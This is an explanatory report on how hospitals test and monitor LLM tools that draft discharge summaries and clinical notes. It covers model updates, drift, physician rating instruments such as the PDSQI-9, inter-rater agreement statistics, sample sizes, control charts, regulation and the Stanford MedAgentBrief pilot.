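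Newer models are usually better, so updates probably improve summaries on average. But a hospital can't assume that every update will improve its own summaries, because its prompt was tailored to the old model. Suppose the old model wrote too little about follow-up, so the hospital added a strongly worded instruction to cover it in detail. Given the same instruction, a new model that already covers follow-up well might fill half the page with it.

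*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends recording the exact model version and reassessing performance after any substantial update. Stanford does something similar for its automated tasks, rerunning a fixed set of test cases whenever a provider updates or retires a model. This works for announced changes, but a hospital has to rerun the tests at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones.

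### The luck of the draw

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. Most settings leave this choice partly to chance, so two runs on the same chart can produce different summaries. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely candidate, though small rounding differences in the computation can still change the result when two candidates are almost equally likely. Mehri and colleagues set the temperature to zero and generated each summary once, without testing how much a second run would differ.

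This variation doesn't change the average, but it affects what a test can show about an individual case. Suppose 5 of 100 drafts contain a serious error. If the model fails on the same five charts every time, the hospital can study them to find out what they have in common. If instead every chart has a 5% chance of a serious error, the next run will produce errors on different charts, and a chart that was summarised well in the test could still be summarised badly later.

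Small samples can also make a tool's error rate appear to change when it hasn't. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 100 drafts will usually contain between one and nine bad ones. If a hospital finds three before launch and eight afterwards, the difference may be due to chance alone.

When developers try several prompts on the same few charts and report the best score, chance biases that score upward. The best-scoring prompt probably suited those charts unusually well, so it will tend to score lower on new ones. Testing the final prompt on fresh charts removes this bias.

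### Summaries that end up in the notes

Once staff rely on a tool, its output can become part of its input. Suppose a nightly draft says that a patient needs another scan in six months, although the radiologist wrote three. A resident pastes the sentence into the next day's progress note, and the following night the tool repeats "six months" from that note. A reviewer who checks the chart will now find support for the error. The measured rate of unsupported claims could therefore fall while the chart becomes less accurate.

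*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) lists feedback loops among the features that make medical AI systems difficult to maintain. Other AI tools also write in the chart, such as ambient documentation tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that these notes can be wordy and formulaic, and can omit relevant negatives (findings a physician looked for and didn't find). If a note doesn't say that a patient had no chest pain, no summary of it can reliably do so. A summarisation tool that did well on notes people typed in 2022 may do worse on AI-drafted ones.

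For summary tools, all this is still more a prediction than a finding, and habits could also improve. A physician who knows that the tool reads signed notes may start writing and signing the follow-up plan a day earlier.

### Three minutes to edit

Retrospective tests usually score the raw draft, but in routine use clinicians edit the draft before signing it, which often improves it. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 LLM drafts and found one confabulation, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the error and the least experienced left it in.

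Time pressure makes careful editing harder. With only three minutes per text, the residents in the experiment by Small and colleagues changed 31.5% of the average LLM text and 44.8% of the average physician-written text. The researchers took the lighter editing as a sign that the LLM texts were better to begin with, and senior physicians found the edited LLM texts more complete. But the edited LLM texts also contained more confabulations, and people may check a fluent text less closely, so the amount of editing doesn't show whether the draft was good or the reader was careless.

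Careful checking also takes up some of the time the tool is supposed to save. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which 17 physicians wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited LLM drafts finished a discharge summary about a minute faster than those who started from scratch, with a confidence interval from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Physicians who hope to save more time could do so by checking the drafts less carefully.

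Users might also verify AI-generated text less as they get used to it, according to Shah and colleagues, who suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents. A pilot of a few weeks could miss such a decline.

### Why live results might be better

Some retrospective tests make the task harder than it will be in practice. The blacked-out passages in the UCSF emergency notes and the missing dates in the Imperial records caused errors that shouldn't occur with live charts. In Groningen, the researchers withheld any hospital course note that physicians had already written, to see whether the tool could work without it. The task would be easier for a live tool with access to that note, but the tool would also copy the note's mistakes.

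Hospitals also improve the tools they use, whereas the version tested in a retrospective study usually isn't improved afterwards. During ChatEHR's pilot, Stanford added real-time data and records from other institutions in response to user feedback. Duke's team found that Scout had added up drug doses incorrectly in discharge summaries, and revised the task to correct the problem.

Users can also recover from a poor first answer. A physician who notices that a ChatEHR summary omits kidney function can ask about it, and about a quarter of ChatEHR sessions involved more than one exchange. A test that scores only the first response doesn't measure this ability to recover. If a tool produces only a single draft, the physician can still discard a bad one.

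Gains and losses can cancel out in an overall score. If a new model halves hallucinations in the same month that a broken data feed doubles omissions, the score may hardly move, and a hospital that tracks only that score would miss both changes.

### Do LLM tools drift?

Hospitals have long used predictive models, for example to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model learns patterns from the records of a particular group of patients, and some of those patterns are accidental. When the patients later change, or physicians order different tests, some of the patterns stop holding. Researchers call it covariate drift when the inputs change, and concept drift when the same inputs imply a different outcome than before. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites a growing body of evidence that both make clinical AI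 tools perform worse over time.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that the expectation of declining performance doesn't apply to general-purpose LLMs. A sepsis model gets worse because it was fitted to one population, and that population changes. Developers don't train a general-purpose LLM for one clinical task in one population. Most clinical tasks are probably outside its training data from the start, yet it can do many of them. A hospital therefore cannot assume that it will get worse over time.

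A tool's performance will probably vary with the prompt, the setting and changes in medical knowledge. LLMs will probably also behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict. A hospital may not know when a vendor has updated a model.

The argument is about a model that stays the same, so vendor updates limit how far it applies to hospitals but don't refute it. Few hospitals will run an unchanged model for years. When the model changes, performance is likely to rise or fall suddenly rather than decline slowly.

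Changing inputs are a more serious difficulty. In the invented example above, suppose the tool had kept its quality of 0.92 on short stays and 0.75 on long ones. Its average would still have fallen from 0.886 to 0.835 as long stays became more common. This can happen even if a tool has no home population, provided some patients are harder to summarise than others. Kellogg and colleagues describe a similar case, an imagined hospital where summaries start to lose information once the input exceeds a certain length. Summaries at that hospital would get worse each year if its charts kept growing longer.

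A fixed model can also become outdated as medicine changes. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could pick out current medical guidelines from outdated ones. The models were less accurate on more recent guidelines, and accuracy declined roughly steadily, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. This should matter less for summaries than for treatment advice, because the facts in a summary come from the chart. But the model still has to decide which facts are relevant, and it might leave out a test result that only a new guideline has made important.

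The evidence on changing prompts counts against the argument less than it first appears to. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small models on prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. On average, these models lost 73% of comparisons against models trained on prompts like those in the test. The study was not clinical, and it measured the advantage of matching training data, not how far a given model's quality falls over time. The models also had something like a home population, because the researchers had trained them on particular users' prompts. A hospital that trains a small model on its own notes should likewise expect the older kind of drift.

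Other researchers apply the traditional expectation to LLMs, some even more strongly. Guan, Bates and Zhou think large models make sensitivity to changing inputs a bigger problem because their workings are hard to interpret. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Stanford's monitoring framework, in which changes in medical practice, and the resulting changes in data, are a reason to monitor both traditional and generative AI.

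Much of the dispute is about what "the tool" means. Kellogg and colleagues seem right that steady decline is a poor default assumption if the tool is just the model. But if it includes everything that produces a summary, such as the prompt, data feeds, users and patients, it will almost certainly change, and the hospital can't know in advance whether for better or worse.

They propose monitoring abilities such as summarisation across all the tools that share a model. In their example, a few complaints about missing information in each of three tools look like noise, but together they reveal the problem with long inputs. Pooling would help much less with a problem specific to one tool, such as a discharge draft generated before the last note is signed. They accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

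*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking drift and system stability, and hospitals responsible for checking that the tool is safe in their workflow. Neither can do the other's part well, because the developer knows when the model changed, but only the hospital can find out, for example, that its residents have started pasting drafts into their notes.

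## How is quality monitoring with physician ratings designed?

A hospital that can't predict whether its summary tool will get better or worse has to keep measuring it. Waiting for complaints or serious incidents is unlikely to be enough, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*. The usual alternative is to have physicians rate a sample of summaries at regular intervals. The meaning of the ratings depends on how the hospital collects them. For example, "88% acceptable" could describe drafts or signed documents, and could cover all patients or only those whose physicians had time to fill in a form.

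### Draft or signed summary?

A hospital that is choosing between two models needs ratings of the drafts, while Mrs. Keller's family doctor cares only about the signed version.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI scribe, or ambient documentation tool, for clinic visits at the University of California, Davis. Physicians rated the AI drafts, scoring how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it. Because they rated drafts and not signed notes, this design can't show how many of the errors reached the patient's record. A hospital that stores both the draft and the signed note can have a reviewer check whether each draft error remains in the signed note, which takes little extra time because the reviewer has already read the chart.

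### Which summaries?

If physicians choose which drafts to rate, they may pick the ones that annoyed them, or simple ones when they have time. A random sample avoids this bias, provided it also includes drafts that physicians discarded.

A random sample contains few of the difficult cases. Suppose a hospital produces 900 drafts for short stays and 100 for long stays each month. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten long stays, so the hospital rates 50 of each kind instead. It finds serious errors in two of the short-stay drafts (4%) and ten of the long-stay drafts (20%). The overall error rate in the sample, 12%, is too high an estimate for all drafts, because long stays make up half the sample but only a tenth of the monthly drafts. Weighting each rate by its share of the monthly drafts gives the correct estimate, 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues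 (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend reporting random and high-risk samples separately.

Yeh and colleagues recommend reviewing each task in proportion to how many people use it. Of Duke's 752 saved tasks, two had completed the central review for use across the whole organisation.

### Who rates, when and against what?

The treating physician knows what happened at the bedside and can rate a draft quickly, but may overlook the same errors when rating as when editing. An independent reviewer has to read the chart first. Either can work, but a hospital shouldn't mix the two in one trend line, because switching from one to the other may change the score even if the quality of the drafts stays the same.

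Independent reviewers also need to know which version of the chart to use. The blood test missing from Mrs. Keller's draft is an omission if they judge the draft by the completed chart, but not if they judge it by the chart as it stood when the tool ran. If they record both answers, the hospital can see that it should run the tool later and that rewriting the prompt would not help.

At UC Davis, half of the ratings came within 3.9 hours of the visit, when physicians could still remember it. A panel that meets a month later can measure trends, but by then a patient's family doctor may have acted on an error in the summary. Hospitals therefore need a faster way to report individual errors, and Yeh and colleagues recommend letting users do so at the point of use.

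### From PDQI-9 to PDSQI-9

Raters need a common set of questions, which researchers call an instrument. The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) was designed for notes that clinicians write. Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and consistent.

LLMs write fluently even when they are wrong, so some of these questions are less useful for judging their summaries. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents an adapted version, the PDSQI-9, from a team at the University of Wisconsin, the EHR vendor Epic and other institutions. A panel of nine physicians, software developers and other specialists revised the items over three rounds. They dropped "up to date" and "consistent", which they thought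 other items covered, and added one item on citations and one on stigmatising language.

| PDSQI-9 item | What the rater judges | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Free of incorrect information | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Cited | Citations present and appropriate | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Comprehensible | Clear and unambiguous | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Organized | Structured so that the clinical course is easy to follow | 0.79 | 0.40 |
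| Succinct | Brief, without repetition | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | Reflects an understanding of the patient's status | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Thorough | Covers all pertinent issues | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Useful | Relevant and informative | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Stigmatizing | Free of stigmatising language | – | – |

The last two columns show how well raters agreed, with 1 as the maximum. The team didn't calculate agreement for stigmatising language, which raters rated yes or no.

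Three senior physicians scored three example cases, which then served as reference material in a live training session. The raters practised, asked questions and scored three more cases on their own. The raters started on the real sample only after the team had established that they agreed.

Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes to rate each summary, including reading the notes, and senior physicians took 10. The two groups gave similar scores, so a hospital may not need its most experienced staff for this work. But the notes were only about 3,000 words per patient, so rating a summary of a long hospital stay would take longer.

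### One rater or five?

The instrument's overall reliability looks excellent on one measure (0.867) and mediocre on another (0.575), mostly because the two measures apply to different numbers of raters.

The 0.867 is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between summaries rather than disagreement between raters. The team used the version for the average of all the raters' scores, and five physicians provided the main ratings. A hospital will usually have only one rating per summary, and a standard formula gives the reliability of a single rating as 0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57. This is almost the same as the value of Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual ratings after allowing for chance. With two raters per summary, reliability would be about 0.72.

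Raters may agree less in routine use than the 0.57 measured here. The researchers produced half of the 200 summaries by prompting two weaker models to make mistakes. Raters can easily agree that a terrible summary is worse than a good one, but most live drafts are probably decent and harder to tell apart.

Random disagreement matters less for a monthly average because it tends to cancel out. But differences in strictness don't cancel out if a strict physician does most of the ratings in June and a lenient one does most of them in July. This version of the ICC ignores such differences, so two raters count as perfectly consistent even if one always scores a point lower than the other. A hospital can limit the problem by giving each rater the same share of the work every month. It can also mix in a few old summaries to check whether their scores have changed.

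Longer notes led to lower thoroughness scores and more disagreement between raters about thoroughness. If a hospital can get second ratings for only some of its summaries, it should probably use them for long stays.

### When two physicians disagree

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a draft contains a serious error, researchers often report Cohen's kappa or Gwet's AC1. Both use the same formula:

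(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance agreement, which matters a lot when errors are rare. The table below shows three invented pairs of physicians who each rate the same 100 drafts. It adapts an example by Abou Mrad and colleagues, who compared clinicians with an LLM judge.

| | Both see an error | Only one does | Neither does | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
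|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors common | 45 | 10 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Errors rare, different drafts flagged | 0 | 10 | 90 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| Errors rare, mostly the same drafts flagged | 3 | 4 | 93 | 96% | 0.58 | 0.96 |

In the second row, each physician flags five drafts and marks the other 95% "no error". Under kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of drafts. The physicians agree on 90%, so kappa is slightly negative. Under AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.89 for the same ratings.

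The physicians in the second row never agree that a draft is bad, yet their AC1 is 0.89. Many researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything, but kappa is the more useful warning here, and the counts are better than either statistic.

AC2 extends AC1 to scales with several levels by giving partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale count as 75% agreement. This partial credit makes AC2 more suitable for PDSQI-9 scores than plain kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. But AC2 shares AC1's weakness, because it will be high when nearly every draft gets a 4 or 5, whether or not the raters can recognise the bad ones.

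Some disagreements between physician raters don't need to be resolved. Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish questions with a right answer, such as whether a note kept an instruction to seek emergency care, from questions on which clinicians can reasonably differ, such as whether a note is complete enough. For the first kind, another clinician can check the record and decide. For the second, the hospital should keep both ratings, because choosing one would hide real uncertainty. In one audit they cite, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

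They also recommend rechecking a random sample of the cases on which raters agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The person rechecking them shouldn't see an automated judge's verdict. In a mammography study, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

### How bad is the error?

The PDSQI-9 doesn't have a harm item. A wrong flu shot date and a wrong blood thinner dose both lower the accuracy score, and the instrument doesn't require raters to lower it more for the dose. Hospitals that want to measure how harmful errors could be have to add a harm scale, like the 0–7 scale in the UCSF studies.

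UC Davis built its whole assessment around harm. During the pilot, in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used the scribe for 7,545 notes. They checked drafts from their own visits for four kinds of error:

- accidental inclusion, meaning something from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person (roughly an inaccuracy)
- omission of something the physician would have written down
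- hallucination
- bias that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients.

Physicians scored each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm). They took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, far less than a PDSQI-9 rating takes, because they already knew the patient.

The hospital asked each physician for 20 ratings, or 620 in all, but received only 356 despite repeated reminders. Of the rated notes, 18% had an omission, 11.5% a hallucination, 9.3% an accidental inclusion and 1.1% bias. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error with a score of 4 or 5. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had such an error, but they may not have been, since the physicians had volunteered and some rated more notes than others.

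The scores depended on individual judgement. One physician gave a 3 to a false statement that a patient was on methadone. A false statement that a patient had diabetes received a 4, and a missing spine clinic appointment received only a 1. Each note was rated only once, so it is impossible to say how often another physician would have given a different score.

UC Davis also combined the scores into a total between 0 and 4. A note starts with one point for each type of error and loses 0.2 points per level of severity. A note with one potentially dangerous omission (severity 5) scores 3.0, the same as a note with two errors of severity 2 and one of severity 1. Only 11 notes scored below 3, so at least eight of the 19 notes with a serious error scored 3 or higher. The median score was 4.0. A hospital that tracked only the total could easily miss a rise in dangerous errors, so hospitals should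 count severe errors separately.

The hospital doubts that it can rely on human ratings alone in the long term, so it plans to combine them with the percentage of words that physicians change, which the vendor provides. In the 960 notes with this figure, the median was 9%, and physicians left 15% of notes unedited. Taylor suggests watching both heavily edited and unedited notes for signs that physicians have become less careful. Light editing can also mean that the drafts were good, so the team is studying how the percentage relates to physicians' ratings. It needs to know this before the percentage can replace the ratings.

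### Stanford's three kinds of monitoring

Shah and colleagues describe a broader programme for ChatEHR that covers both the chat interface and "automations". An automation runs a fixed prompt on a fixed selection of data, for example to find patients who may benefit from hospice care.

Each automation has its own reference set of past patients, with the data used, the prompt and the answers that clinicians settled on. The team uses the scores from its reruns after model changes to decide which model comes next. In daily use, it monitors the following:

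- **System integrity.** Logs record response times, errors and the number of records processed. Over more than 7,500 runs, errors were few.
- **Performance.** Clinicians mark whether they agree with an output while they work. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions on which they gave feedback, and the team adds such judgements to the reference set.
- **Impact.** The team tracks what happens next. Of the patients whom users confirmed as possible hospice candidates, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care.

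The hospice figures show why performance and impact need separate measures. Clinicians can agree with most suggestions and still act on few of them, perhaps because a patient isn't ready yet. Some automations have no performance figure because Stanford launched them before it consistently collected feedback. A hospital should set up its ratings before launch, when it can still get a baseline.

Adding new cases keeps a reference set relevant but makes its scores harder to compare over time. If the new cases are unusually difficult, the score will fall even if the tool hasn't changed. Reporting a separate score for a fixed core of cases solves this.

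For the chat interface, the team compares user feedback by task. Among the five most common medical tasks, approval ranged from 72.6% for summarising a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. Overall approval would therefore rise if users simply asked about discharge more often. Software sorts the requests into tasks, and two clinicians agreed with its choice of medical task in 73.5% of cases on average. An automated fact check also covers 10% of sessions.

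### A reference set for prose

A reference set works well when the answer is yes or no. But a new model will word the same patient's summary differently, so ratings of the old summary don't apply to the new one. Physicians would have to rate every summary again after each update.

One way around this is to list in advance what a good summary of each case must contain. Mrs. Keller's list would include the stopped lisinopril and the follow-up scan in three months. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for Hyperscribe, a scribe made by their company, Canvas Medical. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 lists for 823 cases, taking about 18 minutes on each list. Software then scored seven versions of the scribe against these lists. The median score rose from 84% to 95%, and nearly all of the gain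 came when the company switched to newer models.

The lists are expensive to write, but reusing them costs only about $3,600 in computing per version. Clinicians found treatment plans, including follow-up appointments, especially hard to turn into criteria. The plan is also what the next physician most needs from a discharge summary, so a tool could score well on these lists and still summarise the plan badly.

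### Sorting free-text comments

Ratings can show that a summary has a problem, but comments are better at identifying the problem. Reading hundreds of comments takes time, so Stanford used an LLM to sort those from a pilot of an inpatient chart review tool in the summer of 2025. Twenty-six clinicians generated 783 summaries, gave structured feedback on 172 and wrote comments on 124.

The LLM split the comments into 331 segments and labelled each by topic and as positive or negative. The team had chosen three broad categories in advance: overall verdicts, comments on a task and comments on a feature. The LLM proposed narrower labels within these, and physicians reviewed the results and refined the prompts over several rounds. The final scheme had 44 labels. Of 26 segments about summaries of laboratory results, 21 were negative, as were all six about date stamps.

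Using an LLM to label clinicians' comments tells developers where to look first, but it doesn't measure how often the tool makes a given error, such as getting a date wrong. Clinicians comment on what bothers them, and most of the summaries received no feedback. The LLM can also mislabel a comment, so someone should label a sample by hand and compare the results.

Canvas Medical's experience shows both the value and the limits of comments. One clinician reported that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The company traced the mistake to vague instructions about who was speaking, rewrote them and switched to better speech recognition. Between September and December, error reports fell from 79% of comments to 30%. Shah, Hines and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixes worked. That is plausible, but with 107 comments in all, the share could also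 have fallen because frustrated users stopped writing.

### How many ratings are enough?

One event in 100 ratings, like the single potentially permanent harm in the UCSF discharge study, gives an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. In a hospital with 10,000 discharges a year, that could mean anywhere from 3 to 540 such drafts. Even with no events in 100 ratings, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 300 ratings without an event, because at a rate of 1% the chance of seeing none in 299 ratings is just under 5%.

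Detecting a change takes many ratings too. Suppose 88% of drafts were acceptable last quarter, and the hospital wants to notice if the share falls to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real fall of this size. The approximate number of ratings needed in each quarter is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.88 − 0.80)² ≈ 325

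A slightly more exact formula gives 329 ratings per quarter. At ten minutes each, about 330 ratings take 55 hours of physicians' time. To detect a fall to 84%, the hospital would need about 1,180 ratings per quarter. If the hospital compares each quarter with a fixed target of 88% instead of with another sample, about 150 ratings are enough to detect a fall to 80%.

These numbers assume that each rating is independent, but ratings by the same physician tend to be alike because some physicians are stricter or have harder patients. If each physician rates 11 drafts and the correlation between ratings by the same physician is 0.05, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of 1 + (11 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.5, to almost 500. Recruiting more physicians who each rate fewer drafts reduces this increase.

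Large problems can be detected with far fewer than 330 ratings. For example, only an eighth of the drafts were usable in a small Stanford pilot of shift summaries for nurses, a rate low enough for a small sample to show that the tool wasn't ready.

### Telling a real change from noise

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, compares each month's ratings with the range that chance alone would normally produce. This makes overreaction to random changes less likely than comparing each month only with the previous one.

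Suppose a hospital rates 100 randomly chosen drafts a month, and 88% were rated acceptable during a stable baseline period. The standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) = 3.25 percentage points. Control limits usually lie three standard errors on either side of the average, here at 78.3% and 97.7%. The following results are invented.

| Month | Acceptable drafts | Below the lower limit of 78.3%? |
|---|---|---|
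| January | 90% | No |
| February | 86% | No |
| March | 91% | No |
| April | 87% | No |
| May | 84% | No |
| June | 89% | No |
| July | 81% | No |
| August | 83% | No |
| September | 77% | Yes |

The fall from 91% in March to 84% in May is well within the normal range, and June was fine. But if true quality were still 88%, a month as bad as September would occur only about once in 300 months, so the hospital should look for a cause.

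Because the limit is set to give so few false alarms, it is slow to detect real declines. If quality falls to 80%, each month has about a 35% chance of falling below the limit, so the chart takes about three months on average to give a signal. With only 30 ratings a month, the limit drops to about 70% and the average delay grows to about eight months. To help detect smaller declines, a second rule also counts eight months in a row below the average as a signal, since the probability of such a run by chance alone is only about 1 in 256 for any given eight months.

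A percentage chart is nearly useless for very rare errors because most months will have none. A hospital can instead count the rated drafts between one serious error and the next, and investigate each serious error.

The chart shows when something changed but not why. The cause may be a new model, late notes, longer stays or a stricter rater. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in performance. Software can check the data without physicians. If it detects that patient records have become longer, the hospital can then ask physicians to rate the summaries for those patients.

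### What happens after an alarm?

An alarm is of little use unless the team has already decided how to respond. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts in performance or software updates. For a summary tool, the team might sensibly review any severity 5 error the same day and return to the previous model if the score crosses the control limit after an update. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend setting the criteria for such a reversal in advance. Otherwise, people who have invested in a new version will be tempted to explain away a month of poor scores.

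Many hospitals probably don't have such a plan. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service and found that monitoring and rules for stopping a tool were less complete at launch than data governance and procurement. Researchers can't yet offer hospitals much help with thresholds either. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, future studies still need to clarify which metrics should trigger action.

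### What do official bodies ask for?

Official requirements are much clearer about the need to monitor than about how to do it.

In the United States, a summary tool may never undergo Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review, because the law excludes some record-keeping and decision-support software from its definition of a medical device. Review wouldn't guarantee monitoring either. Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after launch.

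The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance in September 2025 that includes continuing quality monitoring. For evaluation before launch, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for discharge summaries recommends the PDQI-9 for human ratings and DocLens, which checks how many facts from an expert's summary appear in the LLM's version. The framework's post-launch section leaves the spaces for methods and metrics blank.

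The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them on the market, and organisations that use these systems to monitor how they operate. Whether a summary tool counts as high-risk depends largely on whether it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. In Britain, the medicines and devices regulator published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) in September, but its recommendations are for a future framework and are not yet law.

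Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that a November 2026 brief from the American Medical Association assigns separate duties to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. If a vendor changes the model and a hospital doesn't rate the new drafts, the vendor and hospital bear much of the responsibility for an error in a draft that a physician signs.

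### The review of 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article concludes that human oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live.

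That conclusion is too strong. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism. A study can also leave out oversight that exists, especially if the study ended soon after launch. Even if the 12 were a random sample of all deployments, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to 26% of deployments having one. At Stanford, for example, oversight continued after launch through clinicians' feedback on its hospice automation.

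## How far can ratings from the physicians who use the tool be trusted?

Once a summary tool is live, ratings from the physicians who use it are often the only quality measure a hospital has. These ratings are good evidence that a problem exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is because physicians usually choose which drafts to rate and can't report errors they haven't noticed.

### Ten weeks at Sequoia Hospital

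In the Stanford pilot of MedAgentBrief, treating physicians rated drafts about their own current patients. The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in Redwood City, California, where 11 Stanford hospitalists (physicians who specialise in hospital care) treated the patients. JAMA Network Open published the results in May 2026.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new draft for each patient every night. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), the software first drafts a summary from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then works through the other progress notes in order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source. Finally, it checks for claims that the notes don't support. The physicians received the drafts by secure email and could use, edit or ignore them.

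The tool produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 219 of the discharge summaries (57%) and gave feedback on 100 drafts.

| What physicians reported | Drafts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An omission | 25 |
| An inaccuracy | 20 |
| A hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm if left unedited | 88 |
| Potential for mild harm | 11 |
| Potential for moderate harm | 1 |
| Potential for severe harm | 0 |

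For nine of the 11 drafts in the "mild" row, the physician thought that harm was possible but unlikely. (Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) gives 21 mild cases instead of 11, which must be a mistake because the total would then be 110.)

The draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm said that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and decided the draft posed no risk. They may well have been right, but reviewing just the drafts rated harmful can only lower the harm count. To be even-handed, a hospital would also have to recheck some drafts that physicians rated harmless.

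The team told TechTarget that the drafts tended to leave out plans for stable chronic conditions, play down uncertainty about the diagnosis, or mention a detail without enough emphasis. The team added that physicians could identify these omissions when they reviewed the drafts. But a physician had to identify an omission for it to be counted, so the count excludes any that physicians missed.

### Fifteen minutes saved on an 11-minute task

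The pilot also allows a rare comparison of physicians' impressions with EHR logs. More than 65% of physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary. The logs show a saving of at most 2.9 minutes, from 10.7 minutes before the pilot to 7.8 during it, and the difference could be due to chance. Of the seven physicians with baseline data, five became faster and two slower.

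The logs cover only time spent in the discharge summary itself, so they would not include any time saved on reading old notes. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not all. The researchers think checking a draft feels like less work than writing one. Either way, a physician's sense of how well a tool works can be quite different from what a hospital would measure.

Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4 among the ten physicians who answered surveys both before and after the pilot. The drop was statistically significant, but two of the ten got worse. Mental workload didn't change significantly, and three physicians reported an increase. The pilot had no comparison group, so a quieter season or the attention that comes with a pilot may account for some of the improvement. The team warned, according to the medical reference service epocrates, that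 the benefit could disappear if hospitals respond by giving physicians more patients.

Stanford kept the tool in routine use for another six months and turned it off in April 2026, ahead of a similar product from its EHR vendor. The continued use suggests that physicians found the tool useful, but the 100 ratings come from the ten-week pilot.

### Which drafts did physicians rate?

Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40.2%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7.3%). A physician may leave a draft unused because it is bad, because she has already written the summary, or because she hasn't opened the email. If bad drafts were more likely to go unused, the 100 ratings make the tool look safer than it was.

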